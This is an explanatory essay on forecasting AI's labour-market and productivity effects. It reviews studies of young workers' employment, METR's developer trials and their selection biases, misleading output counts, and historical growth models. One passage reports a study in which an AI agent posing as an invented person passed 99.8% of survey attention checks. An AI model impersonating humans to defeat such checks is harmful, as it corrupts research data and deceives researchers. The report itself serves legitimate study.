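Lower wages may only delay the switch. If the price of AI falls by 20% a year, it drops below $28 after about four months. If workers would accept as little as $22, the remaining firms switch after about 17 months, when the price drops below that too. A forecaster who held the wage fixed would correctly predict where the market ended up but expect it to get there too soon. If instead workers could easily earn $35 in another occupation, nobody would accept $28, and the fixed-wage forecast would be nearly right from the start.

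### Evidence on young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

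Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and across all ages employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

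The drop came from less hiring; young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. The drop was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it more as an aid, employment held steady or rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books and written procedures, which is most of what a beginner has, and adds to the knowledge people gain through practice.

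They compared occupations that were similar in other respects to test whether something else could explain the pattern. The table gives the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points. Standard errors are in brackets. An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.

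| Differences between occupations allowed for | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Working from home | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Controlling for education cuts the gap by half or more. One explanation is that the market for new graduates weakened for other reasons, and exposed jobs happen to employ many graduates. But AI may have weakened that market, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect being measured. These data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Exposed and less exposed jobs also followed different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the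 ADP records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

Employers adjusted headcount much more than base pay. The $40 wage in the earlier example would have hardly moved so far, so holding wages fixed has been a reasonable assumption for people who kept their jobs. Pay could still respond later.

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examined hiring and departures since late 2022. It covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, and the difference was smaller for older workers. But fewer permanent contracts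 ended as well, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. A 28% fall in permanent hires of young people is therefore compatible with little or no change in the number of people at work.

In Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. The figure comes from records covering the whole workforce, and because the comparison is within each employer, trouble at particular firms can't explain it. The researchers attribute the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

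Canada gives the most reason to doubt that AI has weakened employment. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, trace the weakness in the youth labour market mainly to teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. AI is an unlikely main cause because few teenagers work as programmers or analysts. The slowing economy accounts for part of the weakness. Business Data Lab (2026) reports that Canadian youth unemployment fell from 14.6% in September 2025 to 12.6% in July 2026, while AI was improving quickly.

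The Bank of Canada found that unemployment risk had risen for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, because they took longer to find jobs, not because more lost them. But it measured that rise from 2019, before generative AI was in wide use. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, concludes that research can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few firms use AI much.

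Together, the studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, but it is unclear by how much. A forecaster who looked only at total employment in those occupations would have seen almost none of this reduction.

### Fewer beginners now, fewer experts later

When firms hire fewer beginners, an occupation has fewer experienced workers years later. A study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, summarised by AI World, found that American firms that adopted AI hired far fewer juniors from early 2023, while the number of senior staff at those firms kept growing. Those seniors learned the job when firms still hired more juniors.

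Suppose an occupation hires 1,000 people a year, each of whom stays for 40 years and counts as experienced after ten. It has 10,000 beginners and 30,000 experienced workers. Hiring then falls permanently by 28%, to 720 a year.

| Years after hiring falls | Beginners | Experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 8,600 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 7,200 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 7,200 | 27,200 |
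| 40 | 7,200 | 21,600 |

For the first ten years, the number of experienced workers doesn't change, because everyone who reaches that stage joined before hiring fell. A ten-year projection would end just as the shortage began. A forecaster who assumed that today's proportions of beginners and experienced workers would last would overestimate the number of beginners in the first decade and the number of experienced workers in later decades.

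If AI can do the work of experienced staff by then, a shortage of them won't hurt employers. If it can't, firms will compete for a shrinking group of experts and their pay will rise, which gives firms a stronger reason to automate that work too. No single firm has much reason to prevent the shortage, because beginners may leave for a competitor after the firm has paid to train them.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

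In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, and ten years have now passed.

The prediction concerned one task, reading images. Extending it to jobs requires assuming that radiologists do little else, although they also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and talk to patients. It also requires assuming that hospitals would order about as many scans as before. If each scan takes half as long to read but doctors order twice as many, hospitals need the same number of radiologists.

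Demand for radiologists did grow, and so did the number of training places. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year, and that radiologists' average income was 48% higher than in 2015. The Bureau's 2024–34 projections have the number of American radiologists rising from 28,200 in 2024 to 29,000 in 2034. The Bureau expects AI to make radiologists more efficient, but expects growing demand for healthcare to outweigh this. Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that his original remark had been too broad, since he had meant it to be about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

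Following the advice would eventually have caused a shortage. Radiology training in the United States takes about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had taken on no trainees from 2017, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped in 2022. At roughly 1,000 trainees a year, a profession of about 28,000 would now be short about 5,000 radiologists.

The case is weak evidence that other occupations are safe. Medical transcriptionists work in the same hospitals and face the same growth in demand, yet the Bureau projects that their numbers will fall by 4.9% by 2034, because AI can now turn a doctor's speech into text, which is most of their job. The programs hospitals used in the decade after 2016 also mostly looked for one condition at a time, while current AI systems can do a much wider range of work. Hinton's critics would repeat the original mistake if they assumed that the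 part of the job AI can't do will stay the same size.

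## Measurements that stop working once AI is in use

A forecaster can replace an out-of-date list of tasks with a newer one if researchers can still measure what AI does at work. The most reliable way to measure this is to compare people who use AI with similar people who don't. These comparisons are getting harder because fewer people are willing to work without AI and because AI changes what some common measures of output mean. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people adopted AI early and software records each change they make.

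### A randomised trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR with 16 experienced programmers, who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

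Because the programmers defined their tasks before the toss, AI could not change what the researchers counted. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished code changes, and AI can raise both without getting more done, for example by writing longer code for the same purpose. This trial measured time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

In a study by Becker and colleagues, tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The researchers examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of the causes were specific to this setting, so the result doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general.

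### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The table shows how AI changed task time in both trials. A negative number means AI saved time.

| Group | Programmers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
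| Second trial, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call their new data on how AI affects programmers' speed an unreliable signal. At face value, the data showed that AI had gone from slowing programmers down to probably speeding them up a little. However, more programmers than before had declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

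Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 75% on the other four, so all ten take 12.8 hours with AI instead of 20, a saving of 36%. A trial randomly assigns each task the programmer submits to be done with or without AI, with equal probability. The programmer doesn't submit the four tasks on which AI helps most, to avoid having to do them by hand. Random assignment works properly for the other six, and the trial measures a saving of 10%.

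A trial understates the average time AI saves if the programmers who benefit most decline to take part. If AI saves seven programmers 10% of their time and another three 50%, the average saving is 22%. If those three decline, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

This bias also hides change over time. Suppose that a year earlier AI saved 10% on all ten tasks, and the programmer submitted every one. Both trials would then measure a 10% saving, although the true saving had risen from 10% to 36%. A forecaster who compared the two trials would conclude that AI had stopped getting more useful.

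METR (2026) therefore considers its second estimate a likely lower bound on the time AI saves. It thinks that programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. The bias may be modest, since only a minority of programmers and tasks seem to be missing. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some people from taking part.

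Which tasks went missing depended on how much time programmers expected AI to save, and in the first trial those expectations were wrong by about 40 percentage points. The missing tasks might therefore have shown smaller savings than the programmers assumed. In the second trial, some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on long tasks, the average time without AI came out too short, which would again understate the saving. Some also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken them.

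METR could pay more or run shorter trials, but the extra cost of working without AI grows as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a task that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it costs the researchers $1,000 without AI and $100 with it. METR could also assign each programmer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, so that nobody would have a reason to withhold particular tasks. But more programmers would then refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

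### The shrinking comparison group

Observational studies also need people who don't use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, only 36 of them were still working without AI, too few to show whether AI users had gained more from the new model than non-users had.

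People who still avoid AI are an unusual group to compare AI users with. At one company, early adopters were already submitting far more code changes than their colleagues before they used AI. Researchers could correct for that difference using each person's earlier record, but that record can't be used to determine what the person would have done later without AI. For example, someone still avoiding AI in 2026 might maintain old code that AI handles badly. If the amount of work on old code is falling anyway, that person's output would drop for reasons unrelated to AI, and the comparison would make AI look better than it is.

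In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, partly because a programmer who appears not to use AI today may be using it privately.

Comparing programmers who adopt a new AI tool with programmers from the year before gets weaker as a method every year. Programmers who adopted AI agents in 2025 could be compared with programmers from 2024, few of whom had agents, though many had chatbots. For someone who adopts a new tool in 2027, the comparison group would come from 2026, when over 70% of developers in a survey cited by He and colleagues said they used AI daily. The comparison would then measure the gain from newer AI over older AI.

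Labour-market research may run into the same problem. The studies of young workers compare occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones. If AI spreads to the less exposed occupations and reduces hiring there too, the gap between the groups will narrow even though AI's total effect has grown.

### What the substitutes can't answer

Researchers can compare two AI models instead of having some people work without AI. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The researchers randomly gave them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants had no reason to refuse, and they couldn't hold back a task, since the researchers chose it.

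A pilot like this can measure how fast AI's usefulness is growing, at least on one task, but not how much faster people work with AI than without it. Repeating the comparison for each new model wouldn't measure that either, because the series would start at Opus 4.6 and include no work done without AI. A fixed task also lacks one of the main strengths of METR's first trial, in which programmers did their own real work.

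Another approach relies on people or firms adopting AI at different times, and compares those that have just started with those that have not started yet. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms this way and found that AI raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output or employment. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck.

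He and colleagues used the same approach within one company. By April 2026, its programmers were submitting 2.09 times as many code changes a month as in early 2025. The comparison between programmers attributes a gain of about 1.5 times to each person's own use of AI. Most of the remaining increase came in early 2026 and affected all the programmers at once, so comparing them can't identify its cause. It may have come from better models, automated code review, or something unrelated to AI. AI's contribution is therefore between 1.5 and 2.09 times. This method detects less of AI's effect as AI spreads more evenly across a workforce.

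The whole company's output would reflect everything AI did, but also every other change over the same period, such as a new product or a deadline. The company had also announced in June 2025 that it wanted to double the number of code changes per engineer. That gave everyone a reason to submit more, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes.

Researchers can also ask people how much AI helps them. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times mentioned earlier come from METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers and refer to the value of their work. The median reported gain in speed was higher, at three times, because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. If a researcher spends an hour with AI on a chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand, the work went 20 times as fast, but if the chart was worth only two hours of effort, the gain in value was twofold. METR suspects that,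 for this reason, Anthropic's staff surveys overstate the gain from AI. Those surveys supplied the fourfold gain in the estimates of AI's effect on research.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value by two or more measures. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

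METR (2026) also tried estimating time savings from records of conversations that seven of its staff had with a coding agent in January 2026. It estimated that the tasks they did with the agent would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit, since people choose AI for the tasks it does well.

### Counts that no longer track value

When researchers can't measure productivity directly, they often count things, such as code changes, scientific papers or new products. A count is a fair substitute for value if the average item stays about as valuable as before:

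total value = number of items × average value of an item

The work needed to produce something used to keep the average value of the output high, because people skipped what wasn't worth the effort. Suppose each code change takes a programmer a day, and the programmer makes the ten most useful ones each month, worth $1,000 each on average. AI then cuts the work to half a day, and the programmer makes ten more changes a month, worth $300 each, that weren't worth a whole day before. The number of changes doubles, but their total value rises by only 30%, from $10,000 to $13,000.

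The evidence from He and colleagues is more favourable to AI than this example. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the company's programmers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did, and the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. But none of these checks measures what the code accomplishes.

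People reviewed the code less closely. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84% of changes. In early 2025, a colleague had usually looked at an accepted change. By April 2026 that was less certain, so a forecaster can't treat counts of accepted changes from the two periods as measuring the same thing.

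Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra code reaches users. The table shows the average change after programmers had adopted all three kinds of AI tool in the study: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
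| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, and releases rose by 30%. The number of new apps on four large app marketplaces also rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A forecaster could conclude from one of these measures that AI has made programming 17 times as productive, or from another that it has made no difference.

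The percentages are averages of each programmer's change, so people who write little code count heavily. If one programmer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. The gains were larger for less active programmers, so the total increase in commits may be well below 180%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains mainly to weak links, since people still have to review the code and prepare releases. The extra code may become useful once those steps speed up. They can't tell whether the new apps are poor or whether users haven't found them yet, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Evidence of falling quality is clearer in other markets. They cite research which found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025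 while average quality declined.

Researchers have estimated r, the returns to AI research, by counting people who publish papers to measure research effort. Suppose actual effort grows by 40% a year, but the number of authors grows by 60% because AI makes papers easier to write. A true r of 1.4 then looks like 1.0, and research that could sustain its own acceleration appears to be only on the borderline of doing so. Conversely, if AI agents do a growing share of the work and nobody counts them as authors, measured effort grows too slowly and r looks too high.

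### Job applications and online surveys

Employers used to learn something from a carefully written application, because writing one took effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for individual jobs. Before language models became available, employers would pay more for workers whose applications were closely tailored to the job, but afterwards they would not. In a model fitted to these data, if written applications no longer reveal anything about ability, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

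The number of job applications also becomes a worse guide to the labour market. If applications per vacancy double, an economist might conclude that twice as many people want work, when the same people are each sending twice as many. Payroll records, which the American study of young workers used, don't have this problem.

Online surveys depend on humans answering them. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. The experiment did not measure how many survey responses already come from AI.

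Even a modest number of AI agents answering surveys could distort estimates of AI use. Suppose 30% of workers use AI every day, and a tenth of the responses to a survey come from agents that all claim to do so. The survey result would be 37%. If the agents' share of responses rose to a fifth the next year while workers' habits stayed the same, the result would be 44%, and a forecaster would mistake the increase for growth in AI use.

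## Past cases of processes that changed themselves

AI's current effects are hard to measure, so forecasters often turn to history. Several past processes fed back on themselves, and people tried to forecast some of them as they happened. The questions for each case below are what fed back on what, what forecasters held fixed, which way they erred, and what ended or limited the loop.

### Malthus and the food supply

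The economist Thomas Malthus made one of the earliest of these forecasts in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). The population of the United States, where land was plentiful, had doubled in 25 years, and Malthus took this as the rate at which any unchecked population grows. He assumed that food production could increase every 25 years by at most the amount the land produced at the start. He put Britain's population at seven million, with just enough food for everyone. If its population grew unchecked for a century, Britain would have 112 million people but food for only 35 million.

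Malthus expected hunger and hardship to keep Britain's population from ever reaching 112 million. He described a balancing loop, in which a rise in one quantity sets off changes that push it back down. When the population outgrows the food supply, wages fall and food prices rise. Couples put off marriage, and cheap labour encourages farmers to clear more land until food catches up. But he didn't allow for a larger population discovering better ways of farming.

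Malthus's limit on food was less wrong than its reputation suggests. Applied to the whole world, his rule allows food to grow tenfold in 225 years, which he thought was far more than any effort could achieve. World population has grown about ninefold since 1800 and people on average eat better, so the food supply has grown roughly as much as the rule allows. But it grew faster than that in the twentieth century. World population rose by about 2.8 billion between 1950 and 1990, while his rule would have fed at most 1.6 billion more.

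Malthus made a larger error about people when he wrote that population "does invariably increase where there are the means of subsistence". In the twentieth century, birth rates fell furthest in the countries with the most food.

### More people, more inventors

The economist Michael Kremer added the link that Malthus left out. The model that Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed gives every person the same chance of inventing something. It is Romer's equation with the whole population counted as researchers:

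growth rate of technology = g × population

Here g is the research productivity of one person. Kremer kept Malthus's assumption that population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is about two thirds. Income per person is then A × P^(α−1), and it can stay constant only if population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, or about three times as fast. Combining the two assumptions gives

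growth rate of population = (g/(1−α)) × population

This loop is self-reinforcing, because more people produce better technology, which feeds more people. If ideas got harder to find, the loop would weaken but not stop. For example, if each invention added a fixed amount to technology (β = 1 in Jones's equation), the growth rate would still rise with the two-thirds power of population.

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population that start a million years ago. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The table applies that figure to selected years. Actual growth is the average up to the next date in Kremer's series, except in the last row, which uses later data.

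| Year | Population (billions) | Growth the fit implies | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 0.27 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 0.43 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 2.33% | 1.81% |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 4.1% | under 1% |

A forecaster who trusted the fit in 1960 would have expected population to become infinite in about 2023. *Doomsday* (1960), by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot, made almost the same forecast. It predicted that population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The choice of day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs, in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), that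 the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The date passed last month, with a little over eight billion people alive. Population growth peaked at over 2% a year in 1963 and has since fallen by more than half, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. Women had more than five children on average until 1965 and now have fewer than 2.5. Our World in Data's *Global fertility has halved* attributes the decline mainly to women's education and paid work, lower child mortality, and the rising cost of raising children.

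All of these causes are connected with rising income and better technology, so the loop helped to end itself. In Kremer's fuller model, income per person gradually rises if population takes time to catch up with technology, and people have fewer children at high incomes. But Kremer was explaining a slowdown that had already begun. Von Foerster's forecast in effect held fixed how people respond to being better off, and population data from before 1960 contained almost no evidence about that response, because few people had ever been well off.

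The failure also took a long time to show. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) compares the 1960 formula with actual population figures and finds that it held until the 1990s. Anyone who checked only total population would have thought the forecast was sound for about thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

Von Foerster probably wouldn't have been surprised. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that the 1960 paper was tongue-in-cheek and that its discussion anticipates social, biological or ecological limits on population.

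Demographers have had to revise their population forecasts. In 2014 the United Nations gave a probability of about 30% that world population would peak this century. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* raises that probability to 80%, because birth rates in populous countries have fallen so quickly.

### The same curve fitted to output

Population growth slowed, but the world economy kept growing at a fairly steady pace, so some researchers now fit accelerating curves to output. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model behind the fit is

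growth rate = s × output^B

plus random shocks, where s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is anything above zero, output becomes infinite at some date.

Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 1.46, and the next doubling takes 68% as long. The latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. If this pattern continued, all later doublings together would take about 41 years, and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full calculation, which uses the whole history, gives a median date of 2047, with a range of 16 years either side.

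To test the model, Roodman fitted it to the data up to each date and compared its predictions with the next figure. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, so a forecaster using the model would have underestimated the industrial revolution. The four figures since 1990 were all lower than the model predicted. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and interprets the model's prediction of it as a sign that growth is unstable. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up, output in one simulation collapsed instead of exploding.

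Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for why economic growth accelerated for so long and has recently been steady. For most of the last 10,000 years, extra output led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. Once richer families started having fewer children, extra output no longer led to more workers, and this feedback loop broke.

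### How good the ancient numbers are

Most of these fits depend on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) argues that the atlas's figures for years before 1500 are mostly guesses. McEvedy and Jones acknowledge that there are almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and nothing to go on for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, yet they give totals for both. They assign 35% of countries exactly the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

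The guesses also depend on assumptions about the shape of growth. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for the year 1 partly by arguing that it fitted better on the rising curve they thought everyone accepted. A researcher who finds a rising curve in the data has partly rediscovered that assumption. Angus Maddison's widely used historical database reuses many of the same numbers, so agreement between the two sources adds little evidence.

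Kremer anticipated some of these objections, arguing that random errors should hide a link between population and growth rather than create one. If population is underestimated at one date, growth afterwards looks too fast, which links low population to high growth. Kremer also got similar results from three other sets of estimates. But Guinnane points out that McEvedy and Jones chose their world totals partly to agree with earlier ones, so the sets are not independent checks.

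The acceleration in the atlas's population figures depends on its guess for the year 1. The atlas has four million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so annual growth rises from 0.037% before the year 1 to 0.061% after it. If the true figure for the year 1 was 1.5 times as high, at 255 million, annual growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%.

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. It finds very little support for a long accelerating trend. A one-off jump around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well. One commenter accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argued that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Roodman, also replying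 to the post, agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and wrote that with data this bad it isn't obvious that elaborate mathematics adds more insight than verbal debate.

One piece of Kremer's evidence depends less on the time series. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have ended up with the most advanced technology. By 1500 the regions did rank in technology in the same order as in land area, from the Old World down to Tasmania, where people lacked boomerangs and stone tools with handles. That order would arise by chance one time in 24. This is decent evidence that population size matters for invention, but the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farmers. The test also doesn't show that growth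 followed a smooth curve.

### Growth in sudden steps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fits the same history with separate eras of steady growth. In the version he prefers, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years when people hunted and every 909 years when they farmed, and it doubles every 6.3 years in the industrial era once the new way of growing has fully taken over. In each era, the economy grew more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. If another step of about the same size happens, the economy would then double every one to two weeks or so. Hanson thought this could happen within a century.

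The forecast for the industrial era itself has been too high. Hanson's fit implied average growth of about 5% a year between 2000 and 2020, on the way to more than 11%, but the world economy doubled in 19 years, which is 3.7% a year.

If Hanson is right that growth changes in steps, a growth trend can't predict the next step. A farmer in the year 1000 with perfect statistics would have seen slow, steady growth and no hint of factories. In Hanson's account, economic growth feeds back on itself because some ways of producing things become possible only once the economy is large enough or has the right technology. But to forecast the size of the next step, Hanson has to assume that future steps will resemble past ones. That assumption rests on three steps, the first of which comes from comparing the human economy with the growth of animal brains.

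### Computer chips

Engineers have long used computers to design new chips, since nobody could lay out millions of transistors by hand. Better chips run better design software, which helps produce better chips. This loop closely resembles the one people expect in AI research, yet chips improved at a steady pace for decades.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year until 1975. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Over the next forty years, doubling every year would have produced chips with about a million times as many components as doubling every two years.

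The revised forecast did well partly because the industry organised itself around it. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would need and when. Makers of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, could design their next machine to that schedule because their customers were planning for the same date. A chipmaker that fell behind could expect to lose orders to its rivals.

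People who used Moore's Law assumed that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a fixed rate, and they were about right. Assuming a fixed cost per doubling would have been wrong, because the industry kept up the pace only by adding researchers. By the end, each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Rising costs and physical limits have since weakened the pattern. The last edition of the international semiconductor roadmap came out in 2016, when only a few firms could still afford the most advanced factories.

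This history is weak evidence against acceleration, because people still did most of the research. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses the same record to argue for acceleration. It estimates the returns to chip research at about 5 for all spending and about 3 for the researchers' labour alone. It then raises the figure because better chips also allow more capable AI, and lowers it because the easy improvements are running out. Its guess is about a 65% chance that automated chip research would accelerate by itself if people did nothing to slow it. But the record covers only a period when companies aimed for a set pace, so nobody knows how chips would have improved if research had suddenly become cheap.

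### Electricity and computers

Electricity and computers each took decades to change nearly every industry. The economic historian Paul David compared them in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened a generating station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew quickly in the 1920s.

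Much of the delay came from the buildings. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and early adopters of electricity often just replaced the engine with a large electric motor. The big savings came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work. But that usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon a building that still worked.

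Here the feedback depended on firms reorganising. Those that did gained more from electric power and bought more of it, and larger power stations made it cheaper. People who expected quick gains from the new motors assumed that factories would stay organised as they were, and so expected the gains too early. With computers, people also made the opposite mistake. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth roughly doubled from the mid-1990s and stayed high for about a decade, so anyone who had taken the statistics as proof that computers didn't matter turned out to be wrong within ten years.

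Part of the delay may come from how productivity is measured. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper of that name. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year. It buys a new computer system, and ten workers spend a year redesigning procedures around it. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%, because the statistics don't count the valuable new procedures the firm has gained. The next year all 100 workers are back in production and make 105 units. Measured productivity rises by 17%, which overstates the gain because the statistics don't count the redesign as an input. The true gain over the two years is 5%.

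Measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J on a graph. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, counting hidden investment in computer hardware and software, the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed.

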